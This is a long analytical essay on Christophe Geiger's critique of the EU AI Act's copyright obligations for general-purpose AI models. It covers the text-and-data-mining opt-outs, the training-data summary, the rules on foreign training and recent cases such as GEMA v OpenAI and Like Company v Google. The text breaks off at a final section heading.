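# Christophe Geiger on the EU AI Act's copyright rules for general-purpose AI

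## What the AI Act requires on copyright, and where Geiger starts

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) is mainly about the safety of AI and its effects on fundamental rights, but it also contains a few lines on copyright that bind the providers of general-purpose AI models. These models, which include large language models, can do many different tasks, and developers can build them into many products. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the policy must respect copyright owners' refusals to let others mine their works for data. The provider must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. According to the Act's preamble, the duty to respect refusals applies even when the training took place outside the EU.

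Christophe Geiger finds these duties insufficient and would replace the system of refusals with a legally required payment to authors. He is a professor of law at Luiss Guido Carli University in Rome, where he directs the Innovation Law and Ethics Observatory, and he has spent much of his career working out what human rights require of copyright law. He applied that approach to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music) in *Elaborating a Human Rights-Friendly Copyright Framework for Generative AI* (2024). He returned to the subject in *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes*, a set of slides for a Munich conference in November 2025.

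### Why training raises a copyright question

Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to decide who may copy a work and on what terms. Reading a novel involves no copying, but a developer who wants a model to learn from it normally has to copy the text first, and may copy it again while cleaning the data and running the training. In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais (2025) lists web scraping, data collection, pre-training and fine-tuning among the steps that often involve copying. He places them in the legal category of text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data.

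Downloading a file is plainly copying. It is less clear whether later steps also involve copying, in particular whether a finished model that can recite a song still holds a copy of it. Geiger puts a question mark after "copyright-relevant reproductions" on his slide about training. He also reports that on 3 April 2025 a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether training counts as reproduction and, if so, whether an exception for text and data mining covers it.

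### The two exceptions of 2019

In copyright law, an exception permits a use that would otherwise need the owner's consent. The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market created two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM).

Article 3 covers scientific research. Only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, can rely on it, and copyright owners cannot opt out of it.

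Article 4 is open to anyone, for any purpose, so it is the provision that matters to a commercial AI company. Geiger explains that, under Article 4, the company must have lawful access to the work and may keep its copies for as long as the mining requires, which could help with the question of storage during training. The exception does not apply if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner", which for online material can mean a machine-readable notice. Lawyers call this reservation the opt-out.

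The directive gives the opt-out to the rightholder, meaning whoever owns the rights now. This is often a publisher or a record producer rather than the author who created the work.

Suppose a publisher puts a novel online without reserving its rights. A university and an AI company that both have lawful access may then mine the text without paying. If the publisher validly reserves its rights, the university may still mine the text for research under Article 3, but the company needs a licence. The novelist has no role in either case unless she has kept the rights or has a contract that covers mining.

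### The duties in the AI Act

The copyright duties stand in Article 53(1). The European Commission's *Article 53* page carries the wording as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

Under point (c), a provider must adopt a policy for complying with EU law on "copyright and related rights". Related rights protect people such as performers and record producers. The policy must in particular "identify and comply with" opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the 2019 directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". This organisational duty exists alongside ordinary copyright liability, so rightholders can still sue a company that ignored their opt-out for infringement. The AI Act adds a public supervisor, the Commission's AI Office, which can ask whether the company has a working policy without waiting for a rightholder to go to court.

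Point (d) requires the provider to "draw up and make publicly available a sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, following a template from the AI Office. A later section covers the dispute over how much detail is sufficient.

Article 53(2) exempts many open-source models from the technical documentation requirements in points (a) and (b), but their providers must still meet the copyright policy and summary requirements. Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The code's copyright chapter, dated 10 July 2025, covers outputs as well as training. Geiger cites a measure in it that commits signatories to technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training content.

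Article 53 does not require providers to pay authors. It leads to payment only indirectly, when a rightholder opts out and then sells a licence.

### What the recitals add

Some of the Act's best-known statements on copyright appear in its recitals, where the EU legislature gives its reasons in numbered paragraphs before the articles. Recital 105, on the European Commission's *Recital 105* page, states that any use of protected content requires the rightholder's authorisation unless an exception applies. It adds that where a rightholder has properly opted out, providers of general-purpose models "need to obtain an authorisation" before mining the work.

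Under recital 106, as published on the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply with the duty to respect opt-outs "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place. The stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's own. Japan, for example, which Geiger calls one of the most permissive legal environments for TDM, lets developers use works for "non-enjoyment purposes", including commercial ones, without permission or payment, although how far that rule covers generative AI is contested. Quintais had already observed in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) that recital 106 applies this extraterritorial reach to the copyright policy, and above all to the opt-out. The recital's sentence on foreign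 training does not mention the summary.

The articles of an EU regulation are binding, but the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble, which contains the recitals, has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the provisions. Courts do use recitals to interpret an article when its wording is ambiguous.

The difference hardly matters for recital 105, because the 2019 directive already produces the same result. Once a rightholder opts out, Article 4 of the directive no longer covers the work, and a commercial company needs consent again. Recital 106 has much less legal support. Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), binds providers who market models in the EU wherever they are established. But where a company is established is a separate question from where it copies works, and Article 53(1)(c)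 does not address where the copying takes place. The argument about foreign training is mainly about whether a recital can fill that gap.

### When the duties began

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the European Commission, the obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

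Providers' duties applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request information and access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, and ask for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission describes these powers in an explanation addressed to providers of the most advanced models, who carry extra obligations on systemic risk. A Commission notice in SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* extends the powers, including fines, to the obligations of general-purpose model providers generally. As of December 2026, a provider that launched a model in the past year can therefore be fined over its copyright policy, while a provider whose only model dates from 2024 still has about eight months to put one in place.

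In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of simplifications that took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the copyright duties, their starting date, the fines and the deadline for older models as they were. (The package does amend an "Article 53", but that one belongs to the EU's civil aviation regulation.)

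One change affects copyright indirectly. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice for general-purpose models through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. It now assesses whether the code covers the obligations and publishes the result. The European Parliament and Council justified this on the grounds that the codes have limited legal effect, since a provider that follows one is not presumed to comply with the Act.

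### How copyright entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal of 21 April 2021 had no provision on copyright. According to the European Copyright Society (ECS, 2025), negotiators added the copyright obligations at the final stage, amid growing concern about what generative tools would do to creators' protection and income. They reached a provisional agreement on 8 December 2023, and the European Parliament adopted the text on 13 March 2024.

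Geiger was finishing his article at the time, and the journal accepted it six weeks after the vote. In a footnote, he objects that the legislature added copyright provisions at the last stage and that these refer to a legal framework "not meant to settle these questions", which he calls "not the right way forward".

One of Geiger's two complaints is about haste. He wants copyright reform to follow an open debate based on evidence, and his precedent is the proposed directive on software patents. The Commission disregarded most of the economic studies on the subject, including some it had commissioned itself, and Parliament rejected the proposal. This is a fair criticism of the procedure, but a rule introduced late can still be good, so the criticism does not settle much about the content of Article 53.

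The complaint about the 2019 directive is stronger. Geiger points out that its preparatory documents contain no discussion of generative AI. The AI Act's copyright clause, a late addition, relies on Article 4, which was itself a later addition to the directive and was written with a different technology in mind. But in March 2023 Commissioner Thierry Breton told Parliament that AI-made art did not need specific legislation, because the TDM exceptions and their opt-out already provided a balance.

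Geiger seems right about what the drafters had in mind. It is harder to conclude from this what their words cover, since legislatures often write rules broadly enough to include inventions nobody has foreseen. Geiger notes that a Hamburg court has treated the making of a training dataset as TDM, and that an Italian law of September 2025 expressly ties the exceptions to generative AI. He does not argue that training is therefore illegal, and in his slides he warns against that result, partly because it could remove researchers' protection under Article 3. His criticism is that the EU applied an existing legal instrument to generative AI without asking whether it was suitable.

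### The two rights on the scale

To judge whether it does, Geiger weighs two human rights, both of which appear in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

The first paragraph of that article protects everyone's right to take part in cultural life and to share in scientific advancement. Geiger combines it with freedom of artistic expression and the parallel guarantees in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights to derive a right to train AI systems for artistic and scientific purposes. He reasons that people use the output of these systems to create and discover things, so a ban on training would cut them off from new means of expression. The claim is even stronger when the training serves research. The right belongs to human beings. A machine has no freedom of expression, and a company cannot invoke human rights to recover its investment in AI.

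The second paragraph protects authors' "moral and material interests" in their works. Material interests concern income, and Geiger derives fair remuneration for commercial use from them, as a later section explains. Moral interests concern the author's dignity and personality. They might let an author object to some kinds of training, such as training a system meant to produce racist material, and he thinks the objection is stronger when the human rights case for the training is weaker.

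Much of this is interpretation. No treaty mentions machine learning, and the Charter's clause, which reads in full "Intellectual property shall be protected", doesn't mention authors. Geiger concedes that one could stretch the clause to cover owners other than authors. He reads it together with the international texts, which put the human creator at the centre, and with the idea that copyright has a social function. A publisher's lawyer could reasonably rely on the Charter's wording alone and conclude that the right protects publishers as much as novelists.

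Geiger's reading commits him to asking whether any rule on training lets useful training go ahead and whether the person who wrote the work gets something from it. He writes that the AI Act "unfortunately" seems to endorse an "opt-out model", which might hold back AI development in the EU and is unlikely to benefit individual creators directly.

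## Geiger's case against relying on opt-outs

In February 2023 the Commission received a written question from the European Parliament about how it planned to regulate a use of AI "which harms artists and rights holders". Commissioner Breton answered on 31 March that the existing exceptions and their opt-out already provide a balance. Geiger argues against this position, which rests on the reasoning that an owner who objects to mining can refuse outright or use the refusal to bargain for a fee.

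In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out on much the same grounds. He compares it with requiring a licence for every piece of content, which would hold developers back, and with an unlimited exception, which would leave owners with no control over mining. Meta funded the study. Partway through, Biga stops using the word "balance" because he thinks every rule on training data takes from one side what it gives to the other.

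Geiger has five reasons for thinking that the opt-out serves neither side well, and they are not equally strong.

### An exception meant for other uses

The people who drafted the 2019 exceptions did not have generative AI in mind, and Geiger finds it "rather surprising" that the Commission thinks them perfectly suited to it. Generative AI affects authors in a new way because a model trained on songs, unlike a researcher who mines articles for a pattern, can produce work that competes with the originals for the same audience. Geiger discusses this competition in the context of American fair use, where harm to the market counts against the person copying. He warns that such competition could discourage human creators and reduce their earnings.

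But the directive defines text and data mining broadly, as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, including "patterns, trends and correlations". Training a model fits that wording fairly well. In 2024 the EU legislature, which by then knew about generative AI, tied model providers' duties to the Article 4 opt-out. The origins of the exceptions therefore do not show that the opt-out works badly, and that claim depends on Geiger's other four reasons.

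### Unclear rules

Geiger thinks the law leaves developers who want to respect opt-outs uncertain about when online content is lawfully accessible, what a valid opt-out looks like, and whether the author or a later owner of the rights makes it. For example, the songwriter, the performers and the record producer may each have rights in a recorded song. If only the producer opts out, the developer cannot copy the recording without the producer's licence, whatever the songwriter wants.

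Geiger and five co-authors add in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Frosio et al., 2026) that the EU has neither a uniform technical standard for reservations nor a central register of them, so developers cannot reliably tell which works are off limits. His co-authors are Enrico Bonadio, Giancarlo Frosio, Andres Guadamuz, Stavroula Karapapa and Irini Stamatoudi.

Much of this can be fixed. Biga's defence of the opt-out assumes standardised, machine-readable reservations. In January 2025 the Commission ordered a feasibility study for a central register, and that November the EU's intellectual property office launched a Copyright Knowledge Centre. A good register would solve the technical problems, but it would not settle whose refusal counts when an author and a publisher disagree. It would also make opting out easier and presumably more common, which would widen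 the gaps in training data that Geiger complains about.

### Missing works

In October 2023 SACEM, the main French collective management organisation for music, announced that it would opt out for all its 200,000 members. SAIF, which represents visual artists, soon said it would do the same, and Geiger expected other organisations in Europe to follow. In a 2025 article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, he argues that opt-outs leave training data incomplete and will make models worse. Developers may also turn to works from regions outside the EU's rules, so that their models under-represent Europe's languages and cultures. Biga has a similar fear about restrictive laws in general, but he does not think the opt-out is restrictive enough to reject.

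Geiger does not measure how much training material opt-outs have removed or how much worse they have made any model. His 2024 article is more cautious, saying only that the exception could become ineffective if many rightholders opt out. The problem also looks smaller in the joint article, where Bonadio and colleagues write that a single work contributes a "negligible fraction" of a model's ability and that even an entire regional news site makes almost no difference.

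Both claims can be true, since one concerns 200,000 musicians and the other a single news site. Together they imply that the damage depends on how much of a particular kind of material is lost. A general-purpose model would probably still work without most French lyrics, though it might write poor French songs. The risk is greater for a small language in which a few publishers own most of the good prose.

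A work that has been opted out is also still for sale, so the size of the gap depends on what a licence costs.

### Who can afford a licence

A model needs an immense number of works, and Geiger calls clearing the rights in all of them a "licensing nightmare". The developer has to find each owner, negotiate, and pay. Large technology companies can manage this, but start-ups usually cannot. Geiger mentions OpenAI's agreements with the *Financial Times*, News Corp and Shutterstock. On this view, a rule meant to protect creators instead shields the largest AI companies from competition.

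Collective licensing could partly answer Geiger's argument that opt-outs favour large developers. If SACEM can refuse for 200,000 members in one announcement, it could in principle also license their works in one contract, and a start-up would then face one negotiation instead of thousands. The mass opt-outs that enlarge the gaps in training data may therefore also make those gaps cheaper to fill. This works best for music, where such organisations are well established, and much less well for the millions of blogs, forums and small websites that no organisation represents. Even a single negotiation may not produce a price that a small company can pay. Geiger's argument therefore still holds wherever collective licensing is missing or expensive.

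### Who receives the money

Even when a developer pays, the money goes to whoever owns the rights. Authors who have signed those rights away must renegotiate with their publisher or producer to get a share, which Geiger says "is not always an easy task". In the CEPA article, he writes that publishers signed many of the first licensing deals without creators' consent, and that what creators receive depends on their contracts.

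By Geiger's own standard, this is the most serious of the five complaints, because the opt-out leaves the author's share to private contracts.

One could answer that the contracts are at fault, and that the law can correct them without changing the opt-out. The 2019 directive already entitles journalists to an appropriate share of what press publishers earn from their right over online uses of their publications. A 2022 Belgian law goes further. Under it, authors and performers who have assigned their rights can claim payment directly from streaming and content-sharing services, and they cannot waive or transfer this claim.

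Google, Spotify, Meta and several record companies challenged the Belgian law. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who gives the Court of Justice independent advice on its cases, published his opinion on 19 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he thinks EU law does not in principle forbid such a right. However, he thinks some of the detailed Belgian rules breach EU law, and that rightholders must remain able to permit uses for free.

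The EU or a member state could perhaps attach a similar right to AI licences. That would help authors whose publishers sell licences, but not those whose publishers never opted out, because there would be no licence fee to share. And a payment that no contract can take away from the author is already close to what Geiger wants.

Some authors want to refuse permission whatever the fee, and none of Geiger's five reasons answers this argument for the opt-out. The opt-out lets at least those who have kept their rights refuse, and Geiger's alternative would largely remove that power.

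### The opposite complaint: training needs permission

Other scholars think the Commission's position gives developers too much. Geiger writes that Tim Dornis, Sebastian Stober and Eleonora Rosati believe training involves copying that the TDM exception does not cover. If they are right, a company needs permission even when nobody has opted out. In *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), Dornis and Lucchi also argue that training may involve reproduction, which must be true for this view to hold.

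Bonadio and colleagues distinguish several versions of the argument. Some scholars say the exception does not cover training at all, and others say it leaves out certain steps. A third group says it should not cover training, on policy grounds, because of the imbalance this would create. The broadest version has some intuitive force, because mining a text normally means looking for information in it, while a model that learns to write lyrics also learns from how they are written.

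Geiger replies that excluding the training of generative models from the definition of TDM would endanger research. Article 3, the exception for universities and libraries, relies on the same definition as Article 4, so a university that trains a generative model for research would lose its protection along with commercial companies. He describes the result as bad for both start-ups and creators.

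This argument is a good answer to the claim that training is never TDM. It is weaker against the claim that only some steps fall outside the exception, since a university could still train a model by avoiding those steps. It is also an argument from consequences, and a court that found the definition too narrow could say so and leave the legislature to write a new exception for research.

### LAION and GEMA

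German courts have ruled on parts of the dispute in two cases. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed a claim by the photographer Robert Kneschke against LAION, an association that had used his pictures to create datasets for AI training. According to the law firm REVERA, the court treated creating the dataset as TDM for non-commercial scientific research, which Article 3 allows. It left open whether Article 4 applied. The ruling therefore helps those who assemble training data for research, but is much less relevant to a company that trains a commercial model. Kneschke appealed, and the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025.

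GEMA, the German collective management organisation for music, had more success against OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had reproduced substantial parts of particular song lyrics in response to prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the model had memorised the lyrics during training, that this storage was a reproduction, and that the TDM exception did not cover it. The court also held that the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers were an infringing communication to the public.

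Geiger criticised the judgment in his Munich slides two days later. He thought the court should have referred the matter to the Court of Justice, and contrasted the ruling with *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a London decision from a week earlier that found no reproduction of the pictures. In the joint article, Bonadio and colleagues go further, arguing that splitting training into separate steps contradicts the AI Act, which they read as placing the whole process under Article 4. They add that memorisation is rare and mostly affects text that appears many times in the training data, such as famous lyrics.

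They are right in their second point that the case should not be read too broadly, because proof that a model stored some lyrics is not proof that it stores everything. Their first point is less convincing. The AI Act requires providers to respect opt-outs under Article 4, but it does not say that Article 4 covers every copy a model might keep. The exception allows copies only for as long as mining requires them, and it is hard to see how a stored lyric still serves mining once customers are using the finished model.

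### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice was a suit against Google by the Hungarian publisher Like Company. In July 2023, one of the publisher's news sites ran an article on a singer's plan to introduce dolphins to Lake Balaton. Like Company later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, for a summary and received a detailed one. It sued over both the chatbot's answers and the alleged use of its articles in training.

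According to the law firm William Fry, Like Company argues that the TDM exception does not apply to the training because the training caused economic harm and did not serve legitimate scientific research. The point about research looks weak, since Article 4 covers mining for any purpose.

Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026, and the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises it in a press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He advises the Court to declare the two questions on training inadmissible. Nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the press publishers' right covers only the "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training. Bonadio and colleagues had already pointed out that the model's training data ended in February 2023, five months before the dolphin article appeared.

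Szpunar nevertheless answered the questions for the sake of completeness. As a general rule, he concluded, developers may use protected works for training without payment under the TDM exception. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, takes this in steps:

- Using works to train a language model does involve reproducing them, so copyright applies.
- The TDM exception covers those reproductions, on a reading of its text, context and purpose.
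- The three-step test does not change the result. This rule of international copyright law confines exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably prejudice its owner.

According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar thinks this freedom has limits, since developers must have lawful access to works and may not take them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. These limits would also answer part of Geiger's complaint that the rules are unclear.

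In the opinion, Szpunar agrees with Dornis and Lucchi on reproduction and with Geiger on the exception, but his view of the three-step test is less helpful to Geiger. Geiger argues in his slides that paying authors helps an exception pass the part of the test on normal exploitation. If Szpunar is right, the present exception passes without such payment, and Geiger cannot say that the test requires it.

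Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, questions the opinion's economics. He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them unsourced. The central one is that publishers can bargain, which he says no competition authority has found. Whether publishers can bargain also matters for the defence of the opt-out, because a right to refuse is worth money only if the other side needs the work and the owner can afford to withhold it. A large news group may be in that position, but a regional news site that depends on Google for its readers probably is not.

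Szpunar's opinion does not bind the Court, and he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The judges began deliberating in November and had not ruled by early December 2026. If they follow his main advice, they will not answer the questions on training. A restrained judgment might suit the European Copyright Society, whose *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) urged caution. But it would leave most of the legal uncertainty that Geiger complains about.

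### Does the joint article fit his own proposal?

Bonadio and colleagues argue that training as such is not reproduction, because a model stores statistical patterns instead of protected expression. If a court finds that some technical copies do count as reproduction, they say, there is "little doubt" under current law that Article 4 permits them unless the owner has validly opted out. Szpunar rejected the first argument and accepted the second.

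The joint article acknowledges that an author can believe Article 4 covers training today and still want to replace it. It describes the present solution as "surely not ideal", repeats Geiger's worries about start-ups and unpaid authors, and ends with a call for a binding obligation to pay individual creators. To that extent, it is consistent with his own work.

The joint article differs in tone, though, and in places in substance. Writing alone, Geiger found Breton's answer surprising. In the joint article, he and his co-authors cite the same answer without criticism, to show that the Commission already held this position before the AI Act. They also describe the opt-out as a "practical route" to payment where licensing makes economic sense, which is close to the Commission's defence. A few pages later, however, they write of its "structural inadequacy". Six authors had to agree on the text,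 which may explain some of these differences. Google, the defendant in the case, funded the research project behind the article, although Geiger and his co-authors state that they worked in full academic independence.

The claim that training is not reproduction poses a deeper problem for Geiger's proposal. His payment would compensate authors for an exception to their exclusive right, and an exception makes sense only where that right applies. If training involved no relevant copying, developers could ask why they should pay for something copyright never restricted. Geiger could still base the payment on the technical copies made during training, or directly on the author's human right to benefit from commercial use. But his proposal is easier to justify if Szpunar is right about reproduction and the joint article is wrong.

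## The training-data summary and models trained outside the EU

Rightholders who have opted out still need to know whether developers respect their choice. Companies rarely publish lists of the works they train on, and a model's answers seldom reveal them. The AI Act therefore requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. In the CEPA article, Geiger explains that the summary should help rightholders opt out and then offer licences for their works. He writes that without any duty to report, it would be "almost impossible" for them to discover that a work had been used. Whether the summary helps them depends on how much detail providers have to give.

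### What the template requires

The Act's preamble prefers breadth to precision. Recital 107 asks for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and it lets providers protect their trade secrets. The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025. Providers start by identifying the model and stating what types of data they trained it on, such as text or images, with the amounts in broad ranges. They end by describing what they did to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. Copyright owners will mostly care about the part in between, which covers the sources:

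- For public datasets, the provider names the large ones and describes the rest.
- For data licensed from rightholders, it states whether it has such licences and for what type of content. It does not have to name the licensors.
- For material scraped from the web, it names its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), gives the period of collection, and lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
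- For data from its own users or from other AI models, it describes where the data came from.

No provider has to list individual works.

### Can a novelist find her book?

If a novelist wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book, what she can learn depends on how the company got the book.

If an author's publisher sold a licence for her work, the summary will show only that the company has licences for text. She would do better to ask the publisher, because Article 19 of the 2019 directive requires those who have taken over an author's rights to report to her at least once a year on how they exploited the work and what they earned.

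If the company scraped the text from a small website, that site will probably not be on the list. A large document-sharing site would be, but readers could not tell from its domain name which of its millions of pages the company copied. The listed tenth of sites may well supply most of the text, since large sites hold so much of the web's content, but this does not help an author whose work is on a small site.

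Her best chance is a named public dataset that she can search. Books3, for example, is a collection of more than 180,000 pirated books that several companies had used for training. In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner made it searchable for *The Atlantic*, so authors could type in their names. This was possible because a journalist did the work and the dataset was already in circulation.

An author will rarely learn from the summary that a company used her book, and she can't use the summary to rule that out. She can also write to the company. Companies that sign the Commission's code of practice commit to naming a contact point and dealing with complaints from rightholders, but the code doesn't require them to confirm that they used a particular book.

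This weakens Geiger's account of what the summary is for. Copyright owners can opt out without knowing about any past use of their work. The provider publishes the summary when it releases the model, so an opt-out prompted by the summary can affect only later models. The summary is more useful for catching a company that ignored an opt-out, or for finding one that might buy a licence. A large news publisher can look for its own domain, compare the collection period with the date of its opt-out, and write to the company. A novelist whose text is scattered across other people's websites can't do any of this. The summary therefore favours large players, which is also Geiger's objection to licensing.

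### Checking whether companies respected opt-outs

According to KIberblick, Advocate General Szpunar also refers to the summary when he discusses how rightholders can check that developers respected their opt-outs.

Six months before the template came out, the European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025) had asked for more. Seventeen copyright scholars, not including Geiger, signed this opinion. They wanted the summary to cover how and when providers respected opt-outs, and the Commission to clarify what providers must disclose about their lawful access to the data. They based this on the principle that courts should read an EU rule so that it works in practice.

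The template requires providers to describe their measures for respecting opt-outs, but a company can describe a sensible measure and still have missed the notice on a particular site. The AI Office will not normally find the mistake, because recital 108 rules out a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data. The Office checks that the provider has a policy and has filled in the template. A novelist, or whoever owns the rights to her novel, still has to prove in court that the company copied it unlawfully.

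When the duties began to apply in August 2025, creators' organisations complained that the rules were too weak. These organisations included the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance and GESAC, which represents authors' collective management organisations. A few days earlier, a wider coalition of rightholders had accused the Commission of largely ignoring their comments on the code and the template.

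A provider that has copied billions of pages could not produce a complete list of works and authors, because the web has no reliable record of who wrote what. A detailed list of sources would also show competitors how to build a similar dataset. Providers could still offer a search tool in which an author enters a title or web address and learns whether it is in the training data. This would reveal much less than a full list, but the template does not require it.

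### Who should supervise

Geiger doubts that the present institutions are adequate. With Vincenzo Iaia he examined what the AI Office can and cannot do for copyright. As Geiger and Iaia (2024), in *Towards an Independent EU Regulator for Copyright Issues of Generative AI*, describe its role, the Office issues the template, makes recommendations and monitors whether providers comply. They think that digital copyright has become complex enough to justify rethinking how the EU regulates it. They call for a pan-European structure that would coordinate the bodies the EU has set up under separate laws on online platforms, digital markets, data and the media. They take up the search for a regulator again in a forthcoming chapter, *Is There a Captain in the Ship?*

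Writing alone for CEPA, Geiger calls on the EU to appoint a specialised, independent copyright authority to ensure that creators receive a fair share of the money and that it is distributed properly. Regulators could also mediate when AI developers and copyright holders fail to agree. National authorities could do the job if there were no European one, but he considers this worse for a single market.

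Independence matters because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also wants Europe to build a strong AI industry. The Commission wrote the template that creators complained about, and it now decides whether a company has filled it in well enough. Its job under the AI Act is to supervise AI companies, which doesn't cover a dispute between a novelist and her publisher over a licence fee. Geiger thinks the present system fails authors most in disputes of that kind.

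There is a good case for using existing bodies. The Commission can already demand information from providers and fine them. A new authority would need legislation, staff and several years before it could do the same, and companies would then answer to two supervisors about the same training data. The EU Intellectual Property Office is a separate agency with its own budget. It runs public databases of orphan works, whose owners nobody can find, and of works that are no longer on sale, so it could plausibly run a register of opt-outs too. Unlike the AI Office, it has no power to investigate AI companies.

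Dividing the work between these two offices seems enough for the current duties, since checking a form doesn't require an independent regulator. The case for Geiger's regulator becomes much stronger if the law also requires AI companies to pay authors, as he proposes, because someone would then have to settle disputes about the amount and monitor how the organisations distribute the money.

### Copying outside the EU

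Much of the copying happens outside Europe, which is a problem for any European supervisor. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs copying within its borders. Quintais explains that the EU's Rome II Regulation, which determines which country's law applies to claims such as infringement, follows this principle. If a company makes all its copies in Virginia and then offers the model to customers in France, American law governs the copying. No mining takes place in France, so in his view the company does not infringe the EU's rules on mining, even if it ignored every European opt-out.

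Under Recital 106, that company should nevertheless respect the opt-outs. Quintais objects that a recital cannot add a rule to an article, and he thinks Recital 106 does so by extending the opt-out to copying that EU copyright law does not cover. Even if a national law made the recital binding, a company that disregarded it would breach the AI Act without infringing copyright. He also finds it odd to punish a provider for breaking EU copyright law when it has obeyed the copyright law that applied to it.

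The European Copyright Society likewise writes that the recital "arguably goes beyond the legal provision it supports". Its view is not fully independent of Quintais's, since he was on the committee that drafted the text and the passage cites him. The Society adds that a breach of the Act leads to a fine, but the Act currently gives the copyright owner no claim for damages. It suggests looking at competition law, where a finding against a company may lead to private claims.

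### The argument for a level playing field

The argument for recital 106 is fairness between companies. A developer in Paris has to leave out works whose owners have opted out, while a competitor in California can train on them, if American law allows it, and sell a better model to the same French customers. Stricter EU copyright rules give developers more reason to train elsewhere.

Quintais acknowledges that the recital fits the AI Act's general principle that anything sold in the EU should meet EU requirements. He reports that Abbamonte calls it a "market entry requirement". Stieper and Denger derive the same result from Article 2 of the Act, which also binds foreign providers.

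The EU regulates how foreign producers make some imported goods. Its 2023 deforestation regulation aims to keep out soy and beef from recently cleared land, even if the clearing was legal. So the territorial nature of copyright does not prevent the EU from making respect for opt-outs a condition of selling a model there. But the deforestation rule is in the regulation's articles, while the AI Act's rule on foreign training is only in a recital.

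The wording of Article 53(1)(c) also supports Quintais. It requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law and "in particular" with opt-outs, which suggests that the duty to respect opt-outs is part of the duty to comply with copyright law and applies only where that law does. A defender of the recital could answer that the instruction to "identify and comply with" opt-outs would add little if it only repeated existing law. That reading is reasonable, but it is a weak basis for a fine of 3% of turnover. The legislature could have settled the matter by adding a sentence to the article when it amended the Act in July 2026, but it did not.

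Eleonora Rosati goes further than the other defenders. She argues that if the copying is functionally essential to a model that people in the EU can use, EU law may apply to the copying as part of one larger process. This would help copyright owners more than the recital does, because they could sue for infringement themselves. Quintais replies that mining data and marketing a model are separate activities under both copyright law and the AI Act. He seems right, because little would remain of the territorial principle if selling the resulting model were enough to bring foreign copying under EU law.

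### Where the servers are

Alexander Peukert proposes, as a compromise, that Article 53(1)(c) should apply if the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais thinks the ordinary rules already lead to roughly this result, because scraping can have a clear connection with EU territory even when the training happens elsewhere.

This makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears. Both scholars would apply the opt-out if a company in Virginia scraped a French newspaper from a server in Paris. If the company collected the same articles from a server in Virginia, it would escape the opt-out under Peukert's test and probably under Quintais's too. The compromise respects territoriality but gives publishers rather arbitrary protection. The server's location has little to do with the newspaper's interests, and a publisher that rents cloud storage may not know where its pages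 are.

Article 53 also leaves out organisations that collect data for others, such as Common Crawl, which archives large parts of the web, and LAION, when they do not provide models themselves. A developer can download their data without visiting the newspaper's site. Quintais finds it hard to see how the developer could then guarantee an effective opt-out.

Geiger prefers what he calls "voluntary extraterritoriality", in which providers promise to offer in the EU only models that have complied with EU copyright law throughout their development. The first draft of the code of practice, from November 2024, moved in this direction. It would have had signatories check whether the suppliers of their datasets had respected opt-outs, wherever the copying took place. The final code dropped that check. Its commitment on opt-outs covers web crawling that signatories do themselves or have others do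 for them, but not ready-made datasets. Companies can also refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

Technical standards may partly achieve the same result. KIberblick reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft want to respect a shared signal against AI training in robots.txt, the file where websites put instructions for crawlers. A crawler that follows the signal does so in any country, and nobody has to decide which copyright law applies.

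### Foreign training in Like Company

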